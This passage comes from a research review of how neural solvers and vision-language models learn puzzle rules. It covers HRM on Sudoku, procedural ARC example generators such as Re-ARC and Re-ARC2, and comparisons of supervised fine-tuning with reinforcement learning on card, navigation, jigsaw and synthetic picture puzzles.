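Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested an HRM trained on 1,000 extremely hard Sudokus and transformed copies of them. It solved 54.5 percent of new puzzles of the same difficulty but sometimes failed when only one cell was empty. Any general procedure for Sudoku can fill a single empty cell, so the HRM hadn't learned such a procedure. On very easy puzzles, it found the right answer and kept it only about 75 percent of the time. Otherwise, it found the answer and then changed it, or never found it. Ren and Liu attribute the failures to training only on extremely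 hard puzzles.

On hard puzzles, HRM's error usually stayed about the same for many rounds and then suddenly fell to zero. Sometimes HRM settled on a wrong grid and never left it. Ren and Liu therefore describe it as guessing. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) instead describes gradual refinement, with the number of wrong cells falling steadily over 16 rounds. These results are compatible, because Rodrigues and Kang's curve averages many puzzles. If HRM solves each puzzle in one jump, but at a different round, the average still falls smoothly. Ren and Liu also found this smooth fall in the average.

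Guessing can also be part of a sound procedure. A good search program makes an average of 22 wrong guesses while solving one of these Sudokus, but it undoes a guess when it finds a contradiction. HRM doesn't do this reliably. Rodrigues and Kang could detect broken Sudoku constraints from its internal state with about 90 percent accuracy. But deleting the part of the state that their detector relied on harmed HRM's answers no more than deleting random parts did. HRM may therefore hold information about its mistakes without using it to correct them.

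Ren and Liu raised HRM's score to 96.9 percent with three changes. They added easier copies of the training puzzles, with some of the empty cells filled in. When testing HRM, they gave it nine versions of each puzzle with the digits swapped and took a vote among the answers. They also took votes among ten versions of the network saved at different points in training.

| Version of HRM | Puzzles solved (%) |
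|---|---|
| Original | 54.5 |
| Easier copies in training | 59.9 |
| Vote over saved networks | 64.7 |
| Vote over exchanged digits | 73.2 |
| Easier copies and vote over exchanged digits | 81.0 |
| Easier copies and vote over saved networks | 82.9 |
| All three | 96.9 |

The easier copies were the only change to the training data. On their own, they added 5.4 points and eliminated the failures on very easy puzzles. They added 18.2 points to the version that voted over saved networks. Ren and Liu didn't test the two votes together without the easier copies, so we can't tell how much of the final score depends on the copies.

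Exchanging the digits alone added 18.7 points, although HRM had already trained on puzzles with exchanged digits. As with TRM on ARC, training on transformed copies hadn't taught the network to treat those copies alike. Unlike a relabelled copy, an easier copy changes the work the solver must do, because some of the steps are already done.

A Sudoku solver may not need transformed copies of puzzles if it trains on enough different ones. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* reports a solver that trained on the full set of training puzzles instead of 1,000, without any flipped, reordered or relabelled copies, and solved 98.41 percent of the test puzzles.

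## Generating new examples from a puzzle's rule

One program can generate as many different Sudokus as needed, but each ARC task has its own rule and so needs its own program. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) presents such programs for all 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, a collection known as Re-ARC.

For each task, Hodel wrote a generator and a verifier. The generator makes a new input grid and its output, randomly choosing whatever the rule leaves open, such as the size of the grid or the number of objects. The verifier computes the output from the input alone, so a user can discard any generated pair if the two programs disagree. The median generator is 40 lines long, and every generator can produce at least 10,000 different examples. Like Cherian and colleagues, Hodel argues that fixed augmentations add little variety and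 can make examples wrong.

### What a generator can change

In one ARC task, three pink boxes, some with holes in them, lie on a cyan grid of 15 by 15 cells. The output has a green border around each box and yellow in the holes. ARC provides only three examples of this task, including the test. Moffitt (2025), in *ARC-GEN*, gives the code of another generator for it, which works like this:

1. Pick a width and a height between two and seven cells for each of the three boxes.
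2. Pick a position for each box, and start again if any boxes overlap.
3. Cut holes of random sizes into some of the boxes.
4. Draw the input and the output together, box by box.

The program never has to find the boxes in a grid, because it has just placed them there. Moffitt notes that this usually makes a generator much easier to write than a solver.

ARC-GEN stays close to the original examples unless the user changes its settings, while Re-ARC varies as much as the rule allows:

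| | Flipped, rotated or recoloured copy | New ARC-GEN example | New Re-ARC example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the grid | Same | Same | Varies |
| Number of boxes | Three | Three | Varies |
| Sizes and spacing of the boxes | Same | New | New |
| Holes | Same | New | New |
| Colours | Exchanged | Same | Vary |

A program that can only handle three boxes passes on every flipped, rotated and recoloured copy but fails on a Re-ARC grid with five. Moffitt found that such narrow programs are common. BARC, an earlier collection, has solving programs for 27 percent of the 400 tasks. They solved everything that ARC-GEN generated, but their success rate on Re-ARC's examples was 3.7 percent. (That is the figure one would get if 4 of 108 programs passed.)

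Some failing programs didn't use shortcuts. "Draw a green border around each pink box" is a reasonable reading of the box task, even though it fails when the boxes are blue. Hodel acknowledges that a task's true rule isn't well defined. He aimed for the broadest reading under which most people who had seen only the original examples could still solve a new one within three guesses, but he doesn't guarantee this.

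A generator can also be too narrow. If it made only boxes without holes, a solver could ignore the yellow part of the rule. Moffitt therefore checked that each ARC-GEN generator can reproduce all of its task's official examples when given the right settings. *TraceViT* (2026) reports that ARC-GEN covers 900 tasks, 500 of them from ARC-AGI-2, and notes that Re-ARC doesn't guarantee that its generators can reproduce the official examples.

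Generated examples are useful for testing as well as training. In a 2025 Google contest for the shortest program that solves each ARC task, entrants could have stored the official outputs in their programs. But the organisers ran every entry on hundreds of generated examples per task, where stored outputs are of little use.

### The effect on a solver that already has flips and recolourings

Hu and colleagues added 1,000 Re-ARC pairs per training task when they trained VARC, but they did not isolate the effect. Zhao and colleagues isolated it by training CHARM, a recurrent solver in the style of HRM and TRM, with and without generated examples for the same number of steps. Both versions also trained on flipped, rotated and recoloured copies. For ARC-AGI-2, they used a new collection called Re-ARC2. The table shows pass@2 on the public evaluation tasks, with the mean and standard deviation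 over three or four runs. The "structured memory" is their more compact way of storing information about each task.

| Tasks | Task memory | Without generated examples | With generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Full table | 59.97 ± 1.77 | 78.50 ± 1.03 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Structured | 62.67 ± 2.43 | 80.71 ± 0.51 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Full table | 15.42 ± 1.51 | 28.23 ± 3.58 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Structured | 18.61 ± 1.63 | 37.22 ± 1.77 |

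The gains on the evaluation tasks are between 13 and 19 points, far more than the variation between runs. Zhao and colleagues generated examples only for the training tasks, so for each evaluation task CHARM still had just the demonstration pairs and their altered copies. Practising other rules on many different grids must therefore have made the shared network better at learning a new rule from a few examples.

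The generated examples improved CHARM's candidate answers as well as the vote among them. With the full table, CHARM's top 1,000 candidates included the right grid for 49.6 percent of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, up from 30.0 percent.

Repeating the evaluation tasks' own demonstrations did not help as much as this variety. CHARM's score on ARC-AGI-1 was 79.5 percent when each of these demonstrations appeared twice per pass through the training data. It was 55.4 percent when each appeared 100 times, which is lower than its score without any generated examples.

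### How a coding agent wrote Re-ARC2

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training tasks, and Re-ARC already covered 391 of them. For the other 609, Zhao and colleagues used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4. The agent followed these steps for each task:

1. Study the official examples and infer the rule. If the rule is unclear, stop and leave the task to a person.
2. Write a verifier that turns an input grid into its output.
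3. Write a generator that makes new pairs.
4. Check that the verifier reproduces every official output exactly.
5. Generate 1,000 different pairs and check each one with the verifier.
6. Compare pictures of the new pairs with the official ones, and revise the programs if anything is wrong.

These checks can miss a misunderstanding that affects both the verifier and the generator. In the earlier task with 2 by 2 grids, "fill the grid with the largest number" reproduces every official output. An agent that inferred this rule could write two programs that always agreed but were both wrong.

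Zhao and colleagues therefore added two reviews. First, people checked the results and found 19 tasks that needed correction. Only two had the wrong rule, and in most of the others the new grids had the wrong mix of colours, shapes or noise. Then Claude Opus 5, a model from a different company, inferred each rule afresh from the official examples and compared it with the programs. It flagged 22 of the 609 tasks. A closer check found that seven had real faults in the generated data, nine had errors in ARC's own examples, and six were false alarms. The same audit flagged 27 of the 400 tasks in the handwritten Re-ARC, a higher rate, but Zhao and colleagues don't say how many of those flags were justified.

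People can also check the examples directly. For each new ARC-style task in *PotARCin* (2026), a team member other than the task's author inspected at least 50 generated examples.

### What the generators' authors already know

Zhao and colleagues concede that solvers trained with and without Re-ARC aren't compared on strictly equal terms. Someone has to understand a puzzle's rule to write a generator for it, which isn't necessary for making a flipped copy. A solver trained on Re-ARC therefore benefits from Hodel's understanding of 400 rules, and one trained on Re-ARC2 also benefits from GPT-5.4's understanding. With longer training, CHARM reached 84.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 46.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 44.6 and 7.8 percent for TRM. Much of this gap reflects the training data, because TRM had no generated examples.

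This help doesn't leak the answers to the evaluation tasks, whose rules no one put into a generator. Nor does the solver receive the rules themselves. It sees only grids, and has to work out for itself what they have in common. (The generators could reveal more. *TraceViT* describes rewriting ARC-GEN's programs so that they also produce the intermediate steps.)

Generated grids can also introduce cues, as RAVEN's answer options did. Hodel points out that a grid can't have both the maximum number of objects and objects of the maximum size. Small objects in his generated examples may therefore indicate that there are many, and a network could use object size to estimate the count. Moffitt's default program for the box task discards every layout whose holes cover fewer than six cells in total, so a solver trained on its grids gets no examples without a hole. The program also keeps boxes away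 from the edge, where a border wouldn't fit. A verifier can't detect such cues, because every pair is correct.

### Separate storage or a shared rule

The full table stores a separate vector for every version of every task, and these vectors make up nearly all of CHARM's learned parameters. The structured memory combines shared vectors for the task, orientation and colour order, then adds a small correction for each version. It takes up about a fifteenth of the space of the full table.

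To find out whether the solver needs anything specific to each version, Zhao and colleagues removed the corrections, leaving only the combined vectors:

| Training data for ARC-AGI-1 | Full table | Combined vectors only |
|---|---|---|
| Without generated examples | 59.97 | 51.50 |
| With generated examples | 78.50 | 79.25 |

Combining the vectors lowered the solver's score by more than eight points without generated examples, but did not lower it with them. One explanation is that a solver with only a few examples of each rule partly memorises individual versions of a task, while one with many examples learns something that works for all versions. The scores for the combined vectors come from single runs, but the eight-point difference is well above the usual variation.

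Zhao and colleagues also ran a frozen-weights test like the one on VARC. They froze solvers trained on ARC-AGI-1 and trained only new memory entries on the demonstrations of 233 unseen training tasks from ARC-AGI-2. The solver with combined vectors learned 512 numbers per task and solved 39.7 percent of the tasks, while the solver with the full table learned about 500,000 per task and solved 19.7 percent. On 114 of the harder public evaluation tasks, they solved 10.8 and 4.5 percent, respectively. As with VARC, learning a short vector was enough for only a minority of the tasks.

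### A familiar rule with a new number of steps

A solver that has learned a rule as a procedure should be able to apply it once, twice or eight times. Zhao and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, in which every cell of a grid updates at once according to its neighbours. In the best-known one, Conway's Game of Life, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three.

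Zhao and colleagues used 1,500 such rules on grids of 16 by 16 cells. The solver had to predict the exact grid after one, two, four or eight steps. For each rule, it trained on 500 examples, all with the same number of steps. The researchers then tested it on new grids for these 1,500 combinations of rule and step count, and for the 4,500 combinations it had not trained on. The table shows pass@2.

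| Task memory | Trained combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 53.94 | 0.00 |
| Combined vectors only | 57.89 | 3.69 |
| Combined vectors plus corrections | 58.86 | 2.73 |

The full table's score of zero is weak evidence about the network, because a new combination has an untrained vector that doesn't identify the rule to apply. TRM had the same problem when it received a random identifier. The combined vectors avoid this problem, because the solver has trained on both the rule's vector and the step count's vector, though never together. It still failed more than 96 percent of the time.

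The results for each step count make the failure clearer. The first two columns give results for the solver with combined vectors and corrections. The other two give results for GPT-5.6, which saw the examples as text and attempted 25 puzzles for each step count from the trained set.

| Steps | Trained combinations | New combinations | GPT-5.6 without tools | GPT-5.6 with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
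| 1 | 99.25 | 1.61 | 66 | 90 |
| 2 | 90.27 | 2.20 | 11 | 78 |
| 4 | 34.15 | 3.71 | 5 | 72 |
| 8 | 11.77 | 3.41 | 8 | 76 |

The new one-step puzzles used rules that the solver had practised with two, four or eight steps, but not with one. It solved on average about 45 percent of the puzzles for these rules at the practised step count, but only 1.61 percent of the one-step puzzles. If it had solved the longer puzzles by repeating a single step, it should have solved at least 45 percent of the one-step puzzles too. It had evidently learned each combination, such as "this rule, two steps", as one transformation and couldn't separate it into single steps.

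The training data allowed this because each rule always came with the same number of steps. The rule's vector could therefore stand for both, and training didn't penalise the solver for mixing them up. The small corrections made it even easier to treat each combination as a special case. With them, the solver got no new combinations right for the first 120,000 training steps, while the version without them got more than 1 percent right within 40,000. Five hundred different grids per rule were therefore not enough to teach the solver a reusable step when the step count never varied.

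Without tools, GPT-5.6 did poorly on anything beyond one step. When it had Python, it could write the rule as a reusable program and run it in a loop, so eight steps were hardly more difficult than two.

### The same rule on a larger grid

A learned procedure should also work on grids of different sizes. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models on ARC-style grids written as text. They used ARC-TGI, a collection of human-checked generators, to vary the grid size while keeping the same 123 rules. Small grids measured up to 15 by 15 cells. Scores are the percentage of grids that were exactly correct.

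| Model | Trained on small, tested on small | Trained on small, tested on large | Trained on large, tested on large | Trained on large, tested on small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5 | 24.3 | 65.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1 | 12.7 | 42.4 | 36.4 |
| T5Gemma | 64.4 | 5.9 | 33.9 | 45.0 |

All three models lost most of their accuracy when they moved from small grids to large ones. Part of the reason may be the length of the text, since a model that has learned the rule can still make position errors among several hundred numbers. Length doesn't explain why Qwen3 did worse on small grids after training on large ones. Small grids are shorter and generally easier, but it solved 51.4 percent of them after training on large grids, compared with 68.5 percent after training on small ones.

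### More types of puzzle or more instances of each

For a developer with limited resources, Zhao and colleagues' results on ARC-AGI-2 favour writing more generators over drawing more examples from existing ones. With the structured memory, CHARM scored 18.6 percent without generated examples, 28.5 percent with Re-ARC's 400 tasks and 37.2 percent with Re-ARC2's 1,000. Using ten altered versions of each Re-ARC2 task instead of 100 lowered the score only to 36.0 percent. But Re-ARC2's additional tasks resemble the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks more closely, so the number of tasks may not be the only reason for the gain.

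Nishat and colleagues varied the number of examples per rule and the number of rules. When they raised the number of examples per rule from 10 to 100, most of the hard rules stayed hard, and the models got worse at some. When they raised the number of rules from 60 to 193, with 50 examples of each, Qwen3's accuracy on the same 50 rules rose from 39.3 to 51.6 percent. These 50 rules were in the training data throughout, so training on other rules had helped with familiar ones, although the total number of examples had also more than tripled. Little of this skill carried over to the original ARC evaluation tasks, where Qwen3 never got more than 3.5 percent right.

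In *Code2Logic*, Tong, Tang and colleagues (2025) kept the total number of questions fixed and used pictures. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model, on about 5,000 questions about the state of games such as Sokoban, spread over 4, 10 or 20 games. The model trained on 20 games improved more than the others on games it had never seen, even though it had only about 250 questions per game, but the improvement was just 1.8 percentage points. In a second test, using 5,000 questions once gave better results on general visual tests than using 500 questions ten times, for the same amount of training. Neither kind of variety made the model much better at unfamiliar games.

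Studies of text puzzles mostly point the same way:

- *RLVE* (2025) compares language models trained on 1, 4, 16 and 256 puzzle generators. More generators consistently led to better results on held-out types of puzzle, even though a single generator can supply unlimited data.
- *ReSyn* (2026) keeps the total at about 16,000 puzzles while varying the number of types, and names variety of types as one of two main reasons for its gains.
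- *Forge* (2026) reports a score of 53.6 on unfamiliar tasks after training on ten types of problem, and 53.0 after training on three with 3.3 times as much data for each. This difference is too small to carry much weight.

Researchers now have enough generators to run the experiment with pictures on a larger scale. *Trace* (2026) introduces 1,000 types of visual task, each with a program that computes the correct answer. The tasks share 277 kinds of scene, so several tasks can require different computations on the same kind of picture. A network that relies on how a scene looks can't distinguish between such tasks.

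## Fine-tuning vision-language models on puzzles

Developers adapt vision-language models to a particular task through further training, called fine-tuning. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Since early 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether supervised fine-tuning makes models memorise their training puzzles.

### Imitating answers or rewarding them

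Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on a question x with a written answer y, making each word of that answer more probable. It minimises the loss −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), where π is the probability the model gives to the next word of the answer, given the question and the words before it. The model can lower this loss by learning the procedure that leads to the answer, but it can also do so by memorising which answer belongs to which question, or by learning phrases that occur in every training answer.

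In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program rewards those with the correct final result. Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. If two of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1, their advantage is about 1.7, and that of the wrong ones is about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The model has no set wording to copy, so training can reinforce any method that gives correct answers, including shortcuts, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

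### Card games and street corners

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two tasks, using the vision-language model Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. One task is the card game General Points, in which the model has to make 24 from the values of four cards, using each card once. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10, but the test prompt states that they count as 11, 12 and 13. For example, with a queen, a 4, a 2 and an ace, the training rule allows 10 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 24. Under the test rule, the same formula gives 28, so the model needs a different one, such as 12 × 4 ÷ 2 × 1.

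In the other task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through real streets and recognises landmarks along the way. It trains with compass directions such as "north" and has to use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test.

Chu and colleagues also changed the appearance of each task while keeping its rule. They trained the model on spades and clubs and tested it on hearts and diamonds. In the navigation task, they trained it on routes in New York and tested it in cities around the world.

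Both methods used the same amount of computing and started from the same model, which had already been through some supervised fine-tuning. The table shows scores on the changed tests, in percent.

| Task and input | What changed | Starting model | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | Values of face cards | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as a picture | Values of face cards | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
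| Navigation as text | Direction words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with pictures | Direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as a picture | Colour of the suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation with pictures | City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score in all six tests, and supervised fine-tuning lowered it in all six. Some differences are small. The scores for new cities match 3, 2 and 14 successes on 18 routes, so the loss from supervised fine-tuning there may be a single route. Even after reinforcement learning, the model failed about 85 percent of the card games with new values.

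Much of the gain on cards came from training the model to correct its own mistakes. After each answer, a program identified any errors, and the model could try again. In the text version, reinforcement learning with ten attempts added 5.99 points under the new card values, compared with only 0.48 with a single attempt.

In the picture version, part of the difference comes from recognising the cards, which the model did better after reinforcement learning and worse after supervised fine-tuning. Chu and colleagues suspect that supervised fine-tuning favoured the many words of reasoning in each answer over the few that name the cards. Ten more runs with other settings didn't solve the problem, so the supervised model never learned the picture version well, even under the training rule. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026), which includes a simpler game with two cards,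 seems from its title to take a different view of what reinforcement learning does for perception.

Reinforcement learning also depended on the supervised stage. Without supervised training, Llama gave rambling responses in which the program could find no answers to reward. If the supervised training went on too long, the model kept applying the old card values, and reinforcement learning couldn't correct this.

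### An instruction that never changed

The score of 1.3 percent in the navigation task is lower than choosing at random among the permitted directions should give. The model may therefore have found the right directions but kept using the old words for them. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with two text-only language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks were General Points and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

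In the Sokoban training data, the commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, Qwen and Llama both scored zero when the test prompt replaced these words with other symbols, such as 1 for up. Lin and colleagues then built a "fake" test, in which the prompt asked for the new symbols but the program accepted only the old words. Qwen scored 93 percent and Llama 90 percent. The models could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the instruction about which symbols to use, because it had never varied in training. The solver CHARM made a similar mistake when its training data paired each cellular automaton with a single number of steps.

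To make the models read the instruction, Lin and colleagues named the commands with four random words in each training example and explained what the words meant. For the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. They also tried including worked reasoning in the training answers. The table shows Qwen's scores in percent.

| Training | Sokoban: familiar | Sokoban: random symbols | Sokoban: larger grid, two boxes | Cards: familiar | Cards: face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 | Cards: five cards |
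|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 6 | 0 |
| Varied instructions | 91 | 84 | 9 | 78 | 7 | 1 |
| Worked reasoning | 100 | 22 | 28 | 95 | 86 | 26 |
| Varied instructions and worked reasoning | 100 | 100 | 40 | 96 | 89 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 55 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 22 |

Varied instructions almost eliminated the trouble with new symbols but didn't help with harder puzzles or with card values above 10, which were absent from the training data. Worked reasoning raised the score on those card values from 6 to 86 percent, which suggests that the model had learned to calculate with whatever values appeared in the prompt.

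The supervised recipe still partly depends on reinforcement learning, however, because its worked reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, after reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Lin and colleagues kept only that model's correct answers. They also chose which saved version of each model to report by its average score on these tests, which could inflate every method's scores. Reinforcement learning worked badly for Llama on Sokoban, reaching only 43 percent on familiar puzzles, so that comparison is weak evidence of how the method performs at its best.

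These results don't contradict Chu and colleagues' measurements. Their models all trained on a single rule, and reinforcement learning still did better than supervised fine-tuning on the new one, so the method matters when the training data are narrow. But more varied data removed most of supervised fine-tuning's disadvantage without any change to the method, so the dispute is as much about the variety of the data as about the training method. Lin and colleagues used only text, so it is uncertain whether their recipe would also prevent the losses on red cards and in new cities.

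Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, also attribute the gap to the data, but point to its difficulty. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, while supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate the answers to those questions too. They sorted photographs into easy, medium and hard by whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the object correctly in all, some or none of eight attempts. Supervised fine-tuning on the hard photographs lowered accuracy on paintings and other artistic versions of the same objects by 14.1 points, while fine-tuning on the medium ones raised it by 1.4. Leaving out the hard examples made supervised fine-tuning generalize better than reinforcement learning. Their tasks were naming and locating objects, so the explanation remains untested on puzzles with several steps.

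Other comparisons favour reinforcement learning. *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models* (Ma, Chern and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning generalized better on mathematical problems with pictures, even when the supervised examples were of high quality. *VAM* (2026) reports the same for unseen chess puzzles in text. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used text grids whose hidden rules the model has to discover, and found that reinforcement learning generalized to rules outside the training set.

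### Learning to put two pieces in order

Jigsaw puzzles are convenient for reinforcement learning because a program can generate them, along with the correct answers, from any photograph. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Jigsaw-R1*, trained four small models on photographs cut into two pieces, which the program had either swapped or left in place. The models had to identify the original arrangement. Before training, they did no better than guessing, and even GPT-4.1 got only 54 percent right.

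Wang and colleagues then tested the models on photographs divided into more pieces, asking about two pieces at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models gave no written reasoning.

| Model | Two pieces | Three in a line | Four in a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 50.4 | 49.6 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training | 98.9 | 65.9 | 53.9 |
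| Qwen2.5-VL-3B after training | 98.8 | 66.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B after training | 98.6 | 65.0 | 53.5 |
| InternVL2.5-2B after training | 99.3 | 63.2 | 53.4 |

The trained models scored between 12.3 and 16.8 percent on 2 by 2 puzzles with eight possible answers, close to the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues interpret the scores on three-piece puzzles as evidence that the skill generalizes to larger puzzles.

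A shortcut would produce almost the same scores. With two pieces, a model only has to notice whether the photograph is intact, because if it isn't, the pieces must be swapped. Suppose a model applies this to n pieces, keeping the current order of the two pieces if the whole picture looks intact and reversing it otherwise. It is right when the picture is intact, which has a probability of 1/n! if every order is equally likely. It is also right when the two pieces really are reversed, which has a probability of 1/2. Its expected accuracy is therefore

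1/2 + 1/n!,

or 100 percent for two pieces, 66.7 for three and 54.2 for four. All four models come within four points of these figures. By contrast, a model that could order any two neighbouring pieces, and guessed about the rest, would get 83 percent with three pieces and 75 percent with four.

The match doesn't prove that the models use this shortcut, since a weak general skill could happen to give similar scores. Researchers could check by looking at the models' answers on shuffled pictures in which the two pieces are still in the right order, because the shortcut gets all of these wrong.

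Training on jigsaws also somewhat affected performance on other visual tasks, such as counting objects and judging which of two objects is closer. Without written reasoning, average accuracy rose from 69.6 to 73.2 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but only from 80.0 to 80.1 percent for the 7B model. InternVL2.5-2B gained ten points, mostly on one set of counting questions.

Wang and colleagues used these other tasks to compare the training methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of jigsaw left the average at 69.5 percent, and reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning reached only 69.9 percent. About half of reinforcement learning's advantage over the untrained model comes from a counting test with 200 pictures, where it gained seven points, or 14 correct answers. The supervised stage hurt here, although Llama had needed it in the card game. The difference is probably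 that the Qwen models could already answer in the required format.

Later jigsaw studies found similar benefits. In *PuzzleCraft*, Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues (2025) gave partial credit for each correctly placed piece and concentrated training on puzzles of medium difficulty for which the model was still trying different answers. Average scores on other visual tests rose by 1.9 to 3.0 points for three sizes of Qwen3-VL. *Agentic Jigsaw Interaction Learning for Enhancing Visual Perception and Reasoning* (2025) reports gains of four to five points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on tests with high-resolution pictures. These gains show that jigsaws can improve a model's general use of pictures, but they don't show whether the model learned a procedure for solving jigsaws.

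### Large numbers of synthetic puzzles

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VisualSphinx*, generated more than 660,000 picture puzzles for less than $1,000. In each puzzle, four pictures follow a rule, and the model has to choose the picture that continues the series. Feng and colleagues made the puzzles like this:

1. They collected about 4,000 questions from Chinese civil service exams and kept 2,400. A language model summarised the rule of each in five short points.
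2. A program produced new rules by changing points and by mixing the points of two rules. After filtering, 40,000 rules remained.
3. For each rule, a language model wrote a script that draws five pictures following the rule and another that draws three pictures breaking it. It did this in three drawing styles.
4. After removing duplicates and poor pictures, the program had 110,000 sets of eight pictures. It turned each set into six puzzles: one basic version, four with the right answer in a different position, and one with ten options.

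The new rules provide variety that flips and rotations can't. The three drawing styles show the same rule in different ways, which discourages a model from relying on a particular look. Moving the correct answer only prevents the model from favouring one position.

Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on 10,000 of the puzzles. On 930 new puzzles, the 7B model improved from 29.3 to 55.9 percent, about level with GPT-4.1, and the 3B model from 23.5 to 52.8 percent. For 71 of the test puzzles, the rules came from exam questions that had not been used for any of the training rules. The gains on these puzzles were similar, at 28.2 and 25.4 points.

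The training transferred much less to other visual logic tests. The 7B model improved from 24.4 to 26.5 percent on VisuLogic and from 20.0 to 25.9 percent on RAVEN, where guessing gives 12.5 percent. It gained 1.1 to 7.0 points on tests of mathematical problems with pictures, while the 3B model got slightly worse on one of the tests.

One possible reason for the difference is a cue in the answer options. One script draws the right answer and the four pictures in the question, and another draws the basic wrong answers. Small differences in drawing could therefore reveal the right answer, even when the rule is unfamiliar. A network given only the options, like the ones that exposed the fault in RAVEN, could test for this cue. The cue may be weaker in the ten-option puzzles, because some of their wrong answers come from other sets.

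The comparison with supervised fine-tuning gives another reason for caution. Feng and colleagues trained one model to imitate the *untrained* 7B model's unchecked answers to random puzzles. Judging by the untrained model's test score, most of these answers were wrong. Accuracy still rose from 29.3 to 39.9 percent, so part of the improvement may come from getting used to the puzzle format. A second model, trained to imitate only correct answers from a larger model, reached 49.5 percent, compared with 55.9 percent for reinforcement learning. Both supervised models got worse on a general test of university subjects, while the model trained with reinforcement learning improved slightly. Feng and colleagues trained each model only once and didn't use equal amounts of compute, so they don't attribute the difference to the method alone.

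### Adding altered pictures

Some developers alter the pictures during reinforcement learning. The clearest comparisons use geometry problems, where a slight rotation usually doesn't change the answer. But in *PuzzleCraft*'s rotation puzzle, the model has to say how far the program has turned a photograph, so turning it further changes the answer.

*Consistency as Inductive Bias* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of training on rotated pictures from the effect of rewarding consistency. Qwen2.5-VL-7B makes half of its attempts from the original picture and half from a rotated copy, if the rotation doesn't change the answer. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1, and both answers in a pair earn another 0.5 if both are correct.

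The bonus favours models that do equally well on both versions. If p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a correct answer on the original and the copy, the expected reward is (p₀ + p₁)/2 + 0.5p₀p₁. A model with chances of 80 and 40 percent gets 0.76, and one with 60 percent on both gets 0.78, although their average accuracy is the same. (Wang and Ling's reward for mirrored photographs had a similar purpose.)

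| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average over several tests (%) |
|---|---|
| Original pictures only | 54.91 |
| Original and rotated pictures, no bonus | 55.35 |
| Original and rotated pictures, with bonus | 57.45 |

The rotated pictures alone added less than half a point. Adding the bonus raised the gain to 2.54 points, but other bonus sizes gave only 1.0 to 1.5 points, so the best result may be partly due to chance.

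Zou and colleagues also tested 754 geometry problems in two orientations. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right in one orientation and wrong in the other on 135 problems before training, 120 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 94 after training with the bonus. Training made its answers more consistent, but even with the bonus, a rotation that shouldn't matter changed whether it was right on about one problem in eight.

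Random noise can help too. In *NoisyRollout*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2025) had the model make half of its attempts from noisy pictures, then trained it as if all the attempts had come from the clean originals. They reduced the noise during training. After training on 2,100 geometry problems, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 1.2 to 2.4 points more on five other tests than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning using the same number of attempts. For the 32B model, the extra gain was 0 to 1.2 points. Noise changes neither the problem nor its solution, so these results are more about robust perception than new procedures.

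A larger change is to present the same task in a different medium. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) describes a model that learned to look up objects in a text and then continued training on pictures of the same task. Training on pictures made it better at the text version with unfamiliar numbers of objects, where it averaged 69.5 percent. Adding meaningless symbols to the text to imitate the length of picture input gave only part of the benefit. The pictures may have broken a shortcut that worked only in text.

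### How much depends on the model

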